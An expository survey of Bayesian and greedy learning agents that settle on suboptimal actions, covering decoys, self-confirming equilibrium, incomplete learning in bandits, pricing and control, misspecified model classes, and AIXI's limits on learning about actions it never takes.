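# Agents that act on a wrong model of their environment: subjective optimality and statistical consistency

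## Beliefs, actions and the data that actions produce

A learning agent is a person, firm or computer program that repeatedly faces the same kind of decision and uses earlier results to choose what to do next. Classical statistics deals mostly with data that arrive regardless of the learner's beliefs, but an agent's data depend on its choices, which depend on its beliefs. A firm that thinks advertising is useless stops advertising, and then has no sales figures that could show otherwise. Such an agent can reason correctly, do what it believes is best, and still settle permanently on a poor course of action. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, trace the economic study of the problem to the 1970s, when Hahn described equilibrium as a state in which incoming data no longer lead agents to revise their theories, which need not be true.

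### The loop

For example, an online shop might use software that shows each visitor one of two banners, where a click is worth 1. The software's long-run records show that half of all visitors click the old banner. The new banner is untried, and the software considers two descriptions of it. Either it is good and 80 per cent of visitors will click it, or it is poor and 30 per cent will. These descriptions are the software's *model class*, the set of descriptions of the environment to which an agent gives any probability. The *prior* is the probability it gives each of them before any data come in, here one half.

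The software now picks the banner with the higher expected payoff. Under its current beliefs, the new banner's expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55 per visitor, against 0.50 for the old one, so the first visitor sees the new banner. Whether that visitor clicks depends on the banner's actual click rate, which is not available to the software. Suppose the visitor does not click. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each description by the probability that description gave to the outcome, then rescales the products to sum to one. The probability of no click was 0.2 if the banner is good and 0.7 if it is poor, so the probability of "good" falls from 1/2 to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.7) = 2/9. This revised belief, called the *posterior*, becomes the prior for the next choice. The new banner's expected payoff is now about 0.41, so the second visitor sees the old banner.

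Every later visitor also sees the old banner. People click it half the time whether the new one is good or poor, so their clicks give the software no evidence about the new banner, and the posterior stays at 2/9. If the new banner is good, the shop loses an average of 0.3 clicks per visitor for as long as the software runs.

Esponda and Pouzo write the loop in general form. In period t the agent holds a belief μₜ over parameters θ, each of which stands for one description of the environment, and picks an action aₜ that maximises expected payoff under μₜ. The environment draws an outcome yₜ from its true law Q(· | aₜ). The agent then multiplies μₜ(θ) by the likelihood q_θ(yₜ | aₜ) and rescales to get its belief for period t + 1. Only the draw uses the true law. The agent chooses and updates using its own descriptions, so an error in them affects both what it does and how it interprets the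 outcome.

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply this scheme to AI systems in *Epistemic Traps*. The action is the system's response, the outcome is user feedback or a reward signal, the true environment is the process that generates the feedback, and the model class is the system's set of world models. This mapping alone does not establish whether a particular language model behaves like a Bayesian with such a model class, which is an empirical question.

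A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every history of actions and outcomes. In *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026), the optimal policy maximises expected discounted payoff, with a discount factor of at least zero and less than one. The shop's software has a discount factor of zero, so it maximises only the expected payoff from the current visitor. With a positive discount factor, a second trial of the new banner would also have value for what it could reveal about later visitors, and the software might abandon the banner later or not at all. If only one action is available, beliefs cannot affect the data through actions, and the problem reduces to ordinary learning from independent data.

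*Regret* is the total payoff an agent loses over time compared with always taking the best action. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) uses regret to distinguish success from failure in bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions whose average rewards it does not know. If regret grows more slowly than time, the average loss per round approaches zero. If it grows in proportion to time, the agent keeps losing at the same average rate, as with the shop's 300 clicks per thousand visitors. The paper's standard example does not require a prior. Each action pays 0 or 1, and the agent tries each once, then always takes the action with the highest average so far. If the best action first returns 0 and another returns 1, the agent never tries the best one again. This is *lock-in*, in which an agent settles on a policy worse than another available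 one and the data from that policy no longer change its choice.

### Two standards and two probabilities

*Subjective optimality* means choosing the policy with the highest expected payoff under the agent's own beliefs, and the shop's software did so for every visitor. *Statistical consistency* means that the beliefs concentrate on the truth as data accumulate, whichever model in the class is true. According to *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016), a consistent procedure must infer the truth "with arbitrarily large accuracy and probability" once it has enough data. The software's beliefs are not consistent, because they can stay at 2/9 forever when the banner is good.

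The two standards use different probabilities. Before the first visitor arrives, the software calculates a probability of 0.5 × 0.2, or one in ten, that the banner is good and the shop drops it after that visitor, because the banner may be poor. If the banner is good, the actual chance that the shop drops it then is one in five. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) distinguishes the *prior-predictive law*, which draws the truth from the agent's prior and then draws the data from that truth, from the *fixed-truth law*, which holds one truth fixed throughout. An agent calculates its expected payoffs under the prior-predictive law, while an outside observer checks consistency under the fixed-truth law for each possible truth. An agent can therefore meet one standard and fail the other without contradiction.

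### What a Bayesian is certain of

A theorem that Doob proved in 1949 seems to close the gap. It relies on the fact that an agent cannot expect its own beliefs to move in any particular direction. The shop's software starts with a probability of 1/2 for "good". A click would raise this to 8/11 and a miss would lower it to 2/9, and the software expects a click with probability 0.55. The expected posterior is therefore 0.55 × 8/11 + 0.45 × 2/9 = 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, the same as the starting probability. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is called a *martingale*, and a martingale that stays between fixed bounds, as a probability must, converges with probability one. A Bayesian agent is therefore certain, under the prior-predictive law, that its beliefs will converge.

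Converging on the truth requires further assumptions. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) assumes that the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that the model is identifiable, meaning that two different parameters never produce the same distribution of data. Under these assumptions, the posterior concentrates around the true parameter value for every true value in some set with prior probability one. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013) gives an example where identifiability fails. One can learn from a coin's tosses whether it favours heads or tails, but not whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter.

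An agent can cause that failure through its own actions. "Good" and "poor" predict different data while the shop shows the new banner, but once it shows only the old one, they are as hard to tell apart as the nickel and the dime. The beliefs still converge, as the martingale argument requires, but to 2/9.

Kaji and colleagues prove a sharper version for a decision maker who chooses x while learning both the intercept α and the slope β of a line, y = α + βx + noise. At x = 6, an intercept of 10 with a slope of 10 and an intercept of 34 with a slope of 6 both predict an average outcome of 70, so someone who always chooses 6 cannot tell them apart. The agent's beliefs converge under any decision rule, but they converge to the true values only if the sum of the squared deviations of x from its average grows without limit. Under some rules the agent, knowing its prior and its own rule, can assign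 probability one beforehand to its beliefs converging to the wrong slope.

### When the prior leaves the truth out

Doob's theorem also does not cover the parameters outside Miller's set, which together have prior probability zero. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, shows how large this exception can be. Suppose the unknown quantity can be any real number and the agent starts out certain that it is 0. The agent will never learn any other value, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by a likelihood, and zero times any likelihood is zero. The theorem still holds, because all the other values together have probability zero under the agent's prior. Esponda and Pouzo add that the theorem does not apply at all when the model class excludes the truth, since the actual data then come from a law that was not in the average under which Doob proved convergence.

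Work on AI safety depends on the same condition. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proves that the posterior concentrates on the true theory if that theory has positive prior probability. It also proves that, for any δ, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the truth never falls below δ times its prior probability. This lower bound is 0.05 when the prior is 1/2 and δ = 0.1, but it is zero, and therefore trivial, when the prior is zero. Even a positive lower bound may be too low to change what an agent does. The shop's probability of 2/9 is well above 0.05, yet the shop never shows the good banner again.

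However, an agent that spreads its prior smoothly over all click rates from 0 to 1 can learn the true rate, even though it gives every exact rate prior probability zero. Learning depends on whether the prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the true value, however small, and "any probability" in the definition of a model class means this when the parameters are continuous. Belot cites Freedman's 1963 result that, for independent trials with finitely many possible outcomes, this condition is both necessary and sufficient for consistency. With infinitely many possible outcomes, it is still necessary but no longer sufficient. Miller defends Doob's theorem on the grounds that in finite-dimensional problems a sensible prior shrinks the exceptional set to zero volume, but concedes that one still cannot say whether any given value lies in that set.

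Belot argues that this certainty is itself a flaw in Bayesianism. A Bayesian who sees a binary sequence one bit at a time and must judge whether the whole sequence is periodic assigns probability zero to failing, although every prior fails on infinitely many sequences. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) extends the objection to forecasters. *Bayesian Humility* (2016) replies that the argument does not work against Bayesians who give up countable additivity, the rule by which the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive events add up. *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2022) argues that the problem largely disappears for learning from a large but finite number of observations, and *Pride and Probability* (2024) stresses that Belot's "typical" failures are typical in a topological sense, not a probabilistic one. Someone judging the agent from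 outside need not settle whether such certainty can be rational, because on all of these views the agent's confidence that it will learn comes from its prior and is not evidence about its environment.

### Two causes of uncorrected beliefs

The shop dropped a good banner because it had too little data, even though its model class contained the truth. Forcing the software to show the new banner to 100 visitors would have produced about 80 clicks and removed the doubt.

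Now suppose the new banner's true click rate is 54 per cent. It is still the better banner, but neither of the software's two descriptions is right, so its model class is *misspecified*, meaning that it does not contain the true environment. Again someone makes the software show the new banner to 100 visitors, and 54 of them click. Each click multiplies the odds of "good" against "poor" by 8/3, and each miss multiplies them by 2/7. Starting from even odds, the software ends up at about 106 to 1 for "poor". It predicts about 30 clicks from the next 100 visitors, despite having just seen 54, and goes back to the old banner. More data of the same kind would make it more certain that the new banner is poor. A theorem of Berk's shows that the description a misspecified class settles on depends on KL divergence, a measure of how badly a model fits. Liang describes a similar agent that sees the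 same signal every time and becomes increasingly certain of a state in which such a run is less and less likely as it continues.

A class contains the truth if a single parameter in it gives the right distribution of outcomes for every action. Liang calls an agent with such a class correctly specified, and Slivkins and colleagues call the corresponding assumption *realizability*. Xu and colleagues suggest a practical test: look for an action whose outcomes no member of the class fits exactly. This test detects the error in the case of the 54 per cent banner, but it can miss errors that appear only when actions are considered together. In a pricing example of Esponda and Pouzo's, the seller's class includes demand lines that give the right average sales at the low price or at the high price, but none that does so at both.

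Esponda and Pouzo make the same distinction between the two causes of wrong beliefs. An agent whose class of models includes the true one can still hold wrong beliefs about situations that its behaviour never brings about. Economists call a steady state with such beliefs a self-confirming equilibrium. If the class excludes the true model, a wrong model may best fit even the data that the agent sees.

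Both faults can be present at once. Without forced trials, the software facing the 54 per cent banner drops it after a first miss, so its model class excludes the true rate and it collects no further data. Correcting only one fault is not enough. Forced trials supply the data but lead the software to "poor", as above. Adding 54 per cent to the other two rates, with equal prior probability on all three, gives a class that contains the truth, but after a first miss the new banner's expected payoff is about 0.45 and the software still drops it.

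Missing data and a wrong class call for different checks. For missing data, the check is whether descriptions that recommend different actions also predict different results from the agent's current actions. Comparing predictions with outcomes will not reveal the problem, because the software's forecasts for the old banner are perfectly accurate. The remedy is *exploration*, which means taking actions for the information they bring as well as for their expected payoff. For a wrong class, the first check is to compare predictions with outcomes, and 54 clicks where the model predicts 30 would reveal the error. Exploration may supply that evidence, but the agent can use it only if someone widens the class or changes how the agent decides. Comparing predictions with outcomes misses errors about actions the agent never takes, so both checks are needed even if one finds no problem.

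To judge a particular agent, then, one has to answer these questions about it, roughly in this order:

- Does its behaviour produce the data that would separate the descriptions it still thinks possible?
- If its model class leaves out the truth, what will it come to believe from the data it gets?
- Which wrong beliefs lead to behaviour whose data keep those beliefs in place?
- Which of them will learning reach from the agent's actual starting point?
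- What in its record would show that the model is wrong?
- Would exploration, a different model class or a more cautious decision rule help, and what would it cost?

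## When the right model is available but the data stop coming

An agent's preferred behaviour may not produce data on the matters that decide its choice, so this is the first thing to check. To separate this problem from errors in the model, we assume for now that the agent's model class contains the truth. If the agent still locks in with positive probability, as the shop did with its good banner, the result is called *incomplete learning*. The term goes back to *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974).

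### Decoys

Slivkins and colleagues give an exact test for *greedy* agents, which always take the action that looks best and never explore. Their agent starts with some warm-up data and a finite class of models, each of which lists the average reward of every action. In each round, the agent picks the model with the smallest sum of squared errors on all the data so far, then takes the action that is best under that model.

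A *decoy* for the true model is another model in the class whose best action is actually suboptimal but has the same average reward under both models. An agent that believes the decoy takes that action, earns on average what it expected, and has no reason to reconsider. A problem is *self-identifiable* if, for each suboptimal action, knowing the model class and the action's average reward is enough to tell that the action is suboptimal. This holds exactly when the true model has no decoy.

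The theorem shows that if the truth has no decoy, the greedy agent's expected regret grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds, whatever the warm-up data. If the truth has a decoy and the agent starts with one sample of each action, there is a positive probability that it takes the decoy's action in every later round, so expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

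Without decoys, the agent succeeds because it cannot keep taking a suboptimal action indefinitely. If it repeats one, the average reward it observes settles near the action's true mean. Because the class is finite, there is a smallest nonzero gap Γ between any action's true mean and the mean another model assigns it. Once the observed average is within Γ/2 of the true mean, models with the wrong mean for this action fit worse than the true model. The remaining models have the right mean, and by self-identifiability each assigns a higher mean to some other action, so the agent switches to another action.

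The proof shows that the agent fails if the warm-up samples of the other actions happen to match the decoy's predictions and the running average for the decoy's own action stays close to its true mean forever. The decoy then fits the data best, so the agent never abandons it. The two events are independent because they involve different samples, and each has positive probability. The lower bound on the probability of failure shrinks exponentially in K/Γ², where K is the number of actions and Γ is now the smallest gap around the decoy, so it can be very small when there are many actions or the models are similar.

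With two arms, the probability of settling on the wrong model need not be small. Suppose the mean rewards are 0.5 for arm 1 and 0.8 for arm 2, but 0.5 and 0.2 under the only rival model. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and the agent starts with one sample of each arm. The rival is a decoy because arm 1 is best under it and has the same mean reward under both models. Rewards from arm 1 therefore fit both models equally well, so the agent can only use its sample from arm 2 to choose between them. That sample is closer to 0.2 than to 0.8 if it falls below 0.5, which happens when the noise is below −0.3, with probability 0.38. The agent then takes arm 1 forever and loses an average of 0.3 per round.

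The 0.38 is only a lower bound. An agent that starts with arm 2 abandons it permanently if the average of its samples ever drops below 0.5, and counting these later failures raises the total to about 0.64. More warm-up data reduce the chance of starting on the wrong arm, to 0.07 with 25 initial samples of arm 2 and to about 0.001 with 100.

If the rival's value for arm 1 is changed from 0.5 to 0.6, arm 1 is still best under the rival, but the rival is no longer a decoy because rewards from arm 1 now count against the rival. If the first sample from arm 2 is −1, the squared error is 1.44 for the rival and 3.24 for the truth. The rival then leads by 1.8, and each pull of arm 1 reduces that lead by 0.01 on average, the square of the difference between 0.5 and 0.6. The agent therefore needs roughly 200 pulls to return to arm 2. Success in the theorem's sense can be slow, and the bound on regret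 reflects this through the factor 1/Γ², which is 100 here.

Whether decoys exist depends on how much the agent can learn about other actions by taking one. If it knows that the averages of two arms add up to a fixed number, it can work out one from the other, and there is no decoy. But Slivkins and colleagues find that greedy agents fail on almost all instances of several standard problems, including those in which the average reward is a linear or polynomial function of the action. A greedy agent can succeed when users differ enough from one another and rewards depend linearly on their features, because different users call for different actions and the agent collects varied data without intending to. It can still fail if the users' features vary in only a few directions.

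The test also applies to agents that observe more than their reward. Two models then coincide on a policy only if they predict the same joint distribution of rewards and observations, so extra feedback can remove a decoy. For example, the shop could ask people who saw the old banner what they think of the new one. This would help only if "good" and "poor" predict different answers.

Nobody knows in advance which model is true, so one has to run the test once for each model in the class, assuming that model is true. If the shop's new banner is good, "poor" is a decoy, because a shop that believes it shows the old banner, which draws the same clicks under both models. If the new banner is poor, "good" is not a decoy, because a shop that believes it shows the new banner and soon sees that 30 per cent of visitors click, not the 80 per cent it expected.

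### What patience can do

A patient agent, unlike a greedy one, also values what it might learn from an action, but it can still stop learning while its beliefs are wrong. Consider a known arm that pays 0.5 in every round, and a risky arm that pays 1 with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.2 if it is poor, with even prior odds. Each success multiplies the odds on "good" by 4 and each failure divides them by 4, so the agent's belief depends only on its *net failures*, the number of failures minus the number of successes. The best policy is to pull the risky arm until net failures reach some number k and then switch to the known arm. The switch is permanent because the known arm gives no information about the risky one.

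Let h be the probability that a good arm ever produces one net failure. The first pull either fails or succeeds, and after a success the arm must produce two net failures, so h = 0.2 + 0.8h². The roots are 1 and 1/4, and the smaller one applies because a good arm succeeds more often than it fails. Reaching k net failures means gaining one net failure k times, so the agent wrongly abandons a good arm with probability 4⁻ᵏ.

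The stopping point k depends on how patient the agent is. At k net failures, the agent can quit or carry on until one more net failure, gaining 0.3 per pull if the arm is good and losing 0.3 if it is poor. With discount factor δ, let g be the expected value, if the arm is good, of δ raised to the number of pulls until that next net failure. Then g satisfies g = δ(0.2 + 0.8g²), and the corresponding value for a poor arm is 4g. Carrying on is worthwhile as long as (1 − g)/(1 − 4g) exceeds 4ᵏ. The table below gives the resulting stopping points. An agent with δ = 0 is indifferent at the start, and the table assumes that it tries the risky arm.

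| Discount factor | Net failures before quitting | Chance of abandoning a good arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.063 |
| 0.99 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.999 | 5 | 0.001 |

For every discount factor below one, k is finite, so the agent has a positive chance of giving up on a good arm. Stopping is still correct by the agent's own standard. If the arm is poor, reaching k net failures takes k/0.6 pulls on average, so raising k by one loses another 0.5 in payoff. The extra pulls help only if the arm is good, which becomes less likely with each net failure, and at some point the discounted gain is too small to justify the loss. An outside observer who knows that the arm is good still sees a permanent loss of 0.3 per round.

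The general form of this policy uthe *Gittins index*. An arm's index is the sure payment per round that would make the agent indifferent between taking it and continuing with the arm, with the option to stop at any time. If the arms are independent, always pulling the one with the highest index maximises expected discounted payoff. With a discount factor of 0.9, the risky arm has an index of 0.54 after one net failure, so the agent continues even though the next pull has an expected payoff of only 0.32. After two net failures the index is 0.35 and the agent quits. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, show that discounting leads to incomplete learning under index policies in general.

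This line of work began with Rothschild's study of pricing. As Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) recount in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, he showed that a seller who chooses among finitely many prices and follows the optimal discounted policy may never learn the demand it faces. Banks and Sundaram strengthened this result in 1992. According to *Bandit problems with infinitely many arms*, they proved that whenever an optimal discounted policy selects an arm, it has a positive probability of selecting that arm forever after. Discounting matters here, because Robbins had already presented strategies in 1952 that achieve the best arm's success rate in the long run, but his criterion was the long-run average, which no finite amount of experimenting affects.

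Some patient agents can still learn completely, however. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, consider a general class of discounted problems in which the optimal policy leads to complete learning in some cases but not in others. The outcome depends partly on the set of actions, as a seller with a continuous range of prices illustrates.

### A price that reveals nothing

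Harrison and colleagues study a seller who offers a price p to one customer at a time and sees only whether the customer buys. The probability of a sale is either 1.4 − 0.9p, a steep demand curve, or 0.8 − 0.3p, a flat one. Revenue is highest at a price of 0.78 if the steep curve is true and at 1.33 if the flat one is. The curves cross at a price of 1, where half of all customers buy under both curves, so the customer's decision at that price does not change the seller's belief about which curve is true.

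Suppose the seller always charges the price with the highest expected revenue under its current belief. If it puts probability q on the flat curve, this price is (1.4 − 0.6q)/(1.8 − 1.2q), which equals 1 when q = 2/3. At that belief, the seller charges the only price at which sales give no information about which curve is right, so its belief and its price stay the same.

A seller that starts from another belief is drawn towards this point. Harrison and colleagues prove that when both curves are linear, the belief never crosses 2/3, so a seller that starts at even odds stays between 0 and 2/3. If the flat curve is true, its probability cannot converge to 0, so it converges to 2/3 and the seller is certain to get stuck. If the steep curve is true, the belief converges to either 0 or 2/3. Beliefs form a martingale under the prior-predictive law, so the expected limit equals the starting value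 of 1/2. If s is the chance of getting stuck when the steep curve is true, then 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 × s = 1/2, so s = 1/2. A stuck seller earns 0.5 per customer, while the right price would earn 0.544 or 0.533, depending on which curve is true.

A belief can be drawn to a point even though its expected change is zero. Loertscher and McLennan (2020), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, explain that the closer the belief is to 2/3, the closer the price is to 1 and the less each customer reveals, so the belief moves less. In the pricing example, a sale multiplies a small distance from 2/3 by about 1.16 and a refusal multiplies it by about 0.84. The two are equally likely and the factors average to 1, but a sale and a refusal together multiply the distance by about 0.97. After 50 of each, about 27 per cent of the original distance remains. More generally, convergence depends on the expected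 logarithm of the factor by which the distance changes. If it is negative in every direction around such a belief, an agent that starts nearby converges to it with positive probability. If it is positive in every direction, convergence has probability zero.

An uninformative price does no harm if the seller never has a reason to choose it. In a second example from Harrison and colleagues, both demand curves have the S-shaped logit form and cross at a price of 0.95. Expected revenue has two peaks, and as the belief passes 0.54 the best price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12, skipping the crossing point. The seller's beliefs then converge to the truth exponentially fast. In simulations of the linear example, the seller lost about 27 customers' worth of ideal profit over the first 500 customers, and the loss kept growing. In the logit example, the loss levelled off at about 4 customers' worth. The linear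 case appears more typical, since most of the demand models Harrison and colleagues tried numerically had a belief at which the seller could get stuck.

The linear example also shows a limit of the decoy test, because the Bayesian seller gets stuck even though neither curve is a decoy for the other. A seller that was sure of the steep curve would charge 0.78, where the curves predict sales to 70 and 57 per cent of customers, and would soon find out if it was wrong. The greedy seller that Slivkins and colleagues study, which acts on the single best-fitting curve, would also learn the truth. The Bayesian seller instead averages over the curves, and the price that maximises its average payoff is best under neither of them. Slivkins and colleagues prove that without decoys any algorithm succeeds if it avoids actions it already knows to be suboptimal. They call this a mild condition, but an agent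 that maximises expected payoff under a mixed belief can violate it. For such an agent, the test must cover mixtures of models as well as single models.

Patience has a different effect here than in the bandit. McLennan showed in 1984 that a seller who follows the optimal discounted policy can still converge to the uninformative price. Loertscher and McLennan extend this to any finite number of possible parameters, but only when the discount factor is small enough. When it is close to one, almost uninformative actions are generally suboptimal, and in the pricing example the optimal policy must then jump across the price of 1, as the logit seller does. Because the range of prices is continuous, the seller can run a small experiment and lose little revenue. The bandit agent can't do this, because each pull of the risky arm has a fixed expected loss at a given belief.

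Traps of this kind are also more likely when feedback is coarse. Loertscher and McLennan argue that if there are more than two possible outcomes, one should not typically expect to find an action that makes all parameters look alike and that the agent would choose at some belief. With only two outcomes, such as sale and no sale, one can. They note an important exception for an action that law or custom has fixed for a long time. The parameters that still fit the record then agree about what that action does, so it is nearly uninformative by the time the agent is free to change it.

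### Estimating and controlling at the same time

Engineers met the same problem when controlling machines and processes. In a common design called *certainty equivalence*, the controller estimates the unknown parameters from past data and then acts as if the estimates were correct. In 1976 Anderson and Taylor reported simulations in which repeated least-squares estimation found the true parameters. *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017) traces the work that followed. Borkar and Varaiya showed in 1979 that an adaptive controller of a Markov chain, a system that moves at random between states, may fail to identify the parameter that governs the chain's movements. In 1982 Lai and Robbins gave a counterexample to Anderson and Taylor's conjecture, in which the controls converge to the edge of the permitted range.

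Keskin and Zeevi prove that this failure does not require an edge. In their main example, the response is y = θx + noise, the true θ is 2.5, the noise has standard deviation 3, and the controller sets x by subtracting 1 from its current estimate of θ. If the estimate reaches 1, the control is 0, the response is only noise, and the estimate stays at 1. An estimate near 1 makes the control small, so the response gives little information about θ and the estimate stays near 1. In 2,000 simulated runs, the estimate converged to 1 in 20 per cent. Their theorem uses the sum of the squared controls as the measure of information. If the sum grows without limit, the estimate converges to the true θ, and if it stays finite, the estimate converges to 1. Both outcomes can occur, and convergence to 1 always has positive probability.

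A changing environment does not reliably prevent incomplete learning. Keskin and Zeevi repeated the simulation with a θ that slowly rose and fell within a fixed range, and again 20 per cent of the runs ended at 1. Change eliminates incomplete learning only when the parameter drifts away from the uninformative value fast enough. If the controller can rule out the value 1 in advance, its estimates converge to the truth with probability one.

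Feedback control gives a simple example of the missing information. Let x be the current state of a system, such as a deviation from a target temperature, and u the control. The next state is ax + bu + noise, with a and b unknown. If the controller uses a fixed rule u = Kx, the next state is (a + bK)x + noise. However long the controller runs, the data can determine only the sum a + bK, because every pair of values for a and b with the same sum fits equally well.

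Suppose that a = b = 1 and that the controller minimizes the expected sum of the squared next state and the squared control, one step ahead. For a given x, the part of the cost it can influence is ((a + bK)² + K²)x², which is smallest at K = −ab/(1 + b²). With the true values, this gives K = −1/2 and a cost of 0.5x². Now suppose the controller estimates a as 5/3 and b as 2. It computes K = −(10/3)/5 = −2/3 and predicts that the next state will be 5/3 − 4/3 = 1/3 of the current one, plus noise. The true system gives 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, as predicted. The cost is 1/9 + 4/9 = 0.556 times x², which also matches the prediction. The controller overestimates the strength of its control by a factor of two, and its cost is 11 per cent higher than necessary, but it cannot discover this from any amount of further data collected under this rule.

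The pair (5/3, 2) is one of a curve of self-confirming pairs, given by a′ = (1 + b′²)/(1 + b′) for any positive estimate b′, with K = −b′/(1 + b′). The true values lie on this curve at b′ = 1. As b′ approaches 0 or infinity, the policy gets worse and its cost approaches x², twice the minimum. Every point on the curve except the true one is what Slivkins and colleagues call a decoy, and some decoys lie arbitrarily close to the true values.

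*Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee, 2026) studies when certainty equivalence avoids this. LQR, the linear-quadratic regulator, is the standard problem of controlling a linear system at the lowest total quadratic cost. The paper's central condition is *controller identifiability*, which Liu introduced earlier in 2026. It holds if every *invisible* change in the parameters is *harmless*. A change is invisible if it leaves the distribution of the data under the optimal controller unchanged. It is harmless if a controller designed for the changed parameters performs just as well on the true system, up to second order in the size of the change. The learner therefore needs to know only as much of the system as affects the choice of controller.

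The one-step example violates the condition. Under the optimal K = −1/2, raising a by 0.1 and b by 0.2 leaves a + bK at 0.5, so the data would look the same. But the change matters for control, because a controller designed for the values 1.1 and 1.2 would use K = −0.54.

The difficulty disappears if there is no penalty on u. The controller then tries to cancel the current state completely and uses K = −a/b, so that a + bK = 0. Invisible changes now scale a and b by the same factor, which leaves their ratio, and hence the controller, unchanged. A controller with estimates a′ and b′ sets K = −a′/b′ and predicts that the next state will be pure noise. If a′/b′ differs from a/b, some of the current state carries over and the data contradict the estimates. When u is penalized, the controller deliberately leaves part of the state uncancelled, and a wrong model can correctly predict what remains.

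Vignola and colleagues prove that when controller identifiability holds, certainty equivalence with a short exploratory warm-up has an expected regret of at most a constant times the squared logarithm of the number of steps. For a family that contains a system where identifiability fails, they prove that no learning policy can guarantee regret below the order of the square root of the number of steps. Regret of that order comes from the exploration that the learner then needs. It is not lock-in, since the average loss still vanishes.

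In larger systems, removing the penalty on inputs is not always enough. In the family of systems used to prove the lower bound, an input acts directly on one part of the state and affects another part with an unknown strength θ. If θ is zero, the best controller does nothing and so learns nothing about θ, but small positive and small negative values of θ require opposite inputs. The lower bound holds even without a penalty on the input. Vignola and colleagues prove that the condition holds if inputs carry no penalty and the learner knows the directions in which they can push the state. For a pole balanced on a cart, knowing the pole's length is enough to meet the second requirement, and in simulations a learner without that knowledge accumulated regret visibly faster.

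Controller identifiability depends on the true parameters, so in general one cannot verify it before learning. It follows from prior knowledge in some classes, as in the cart example, but otherwise a designer has to check it for every system the class allows. Systems that barely satisfy it also need attention, because the constant in the regret bound can grow without limit as the true system approaches one where the condition fails.

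### Self-confirming equilibrium

These agents end up in self-confirming equilibria, which Fudenberg and Levine defined in 1993 for games with several players. For a single agent, such an equilibrium consists of a policy and a belief. The policy is optimal under the belief, and every model to which the belief gives positive probability correctly predicts the distribution of observations the agent gets by following the policy.

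A decoy together with its best action is a self-confirming equilibrium in which the agent is certain of one wrong model. The stuck seller is in an equilibrium with a mixed belief, since both demand curves correctly predict sales at a price of 1. For the patient bandit agent, an optimal policy must account for the value of information, so the first requirement becomes harder to meet as the discount factor rises. This is why the agent with a discount factor of 0.9 settles on the known arm after two net failures but not after one. An agent in a self-confirming equilibrium can still act optimally in the true system. With free control, for example, a controller does so even when its estimates of a and b are both twice the true values.

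The definition identifies the equilibria where an agent could settle, but it doesn't give the probability that the agent reaches them. That probability depends on the learning rule and the starting point. It was at least 0.38 in the two-armed example, 4⁻ᵏ for the patient agent, and either one half or one for the seller at even odds. Showing that no such equilibrium exists can be enough to prove that the agent learns the truth from every starting point. Loertscher and McLennan prove that if an agent considers finitely many parameters and its action varies continuously with its belief, the belief almost surely converges either to certainty about one parameter or to a belief at which the agent chooses an uninformative action. When the class contains the truth, the agent cannot become certain of a parameter whose predictions the data keep contradicting, so an agent of this type that never has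 reason to choose an uninformative action will learn the truth.

To apply the definition to an agent, we consider each model in the class as the possible truth, paired with each policy the agent might settle on. For each pair, we find the models that predict the same data as the assumed truth under that policy, and check whether any belief over them would make the policy optimal. If one would, and another policy is better under the assumed truth, then incomplete learning is possible when that model is true. This procedure requires the model class to contain the truth, since otherwise there may be no model that predicts the data exactly. The corresponding concept for that case, Berk–Nash equilibrium, requires only the best available fit.

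## General-purpose Bayesian agents and the hold of the prior

The agents described so far considered a few models or a single family of them. The standard test of whether a much broader model class would prevent their mistakes is AIXI, an agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but it is useful here because, if even AIXI locks in, the cause can't be a shortage of computing power or of computable models.

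At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its model class contains every computable environment, roughly every environment whose responses a program could generate. Each environment has a prior weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so ten extra bits cut the weight by a factor of about a thousand. The weighted average of these environments is the *universal mixture*, written ξ. AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward under ξ.

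This breadth is enough for an agent that only predicts. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, recall that a predictor with a universal prior makes at most a multiple of K errors on any computable sequence of bits. Changing the programming language alters program lengths by no more than a constant, so the guarantee holds in any language.

### What AIXI learns about its own policy

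The *value* of a policy is its expected discounted future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that if the true environment is in the class, the value a Bayesian agent expects from its own policy converges to the true value. If the true environment has prior weight w, the mixture gives every event at least w times its true probability. By a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins (1962), the agent's forecasts therefore approach the true probabilities along the path it actually follows.

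The result covers predictions about the consequences of what the agent does (*on-policy* prediction), but not about actions its policy never takes (*off-policy* prediction). AIXI can therefore go on underrating a policy it does not follow. In the long run, its behaviour can come close to a self-confirming equilibrium, even though its model class contains every computable alternative.

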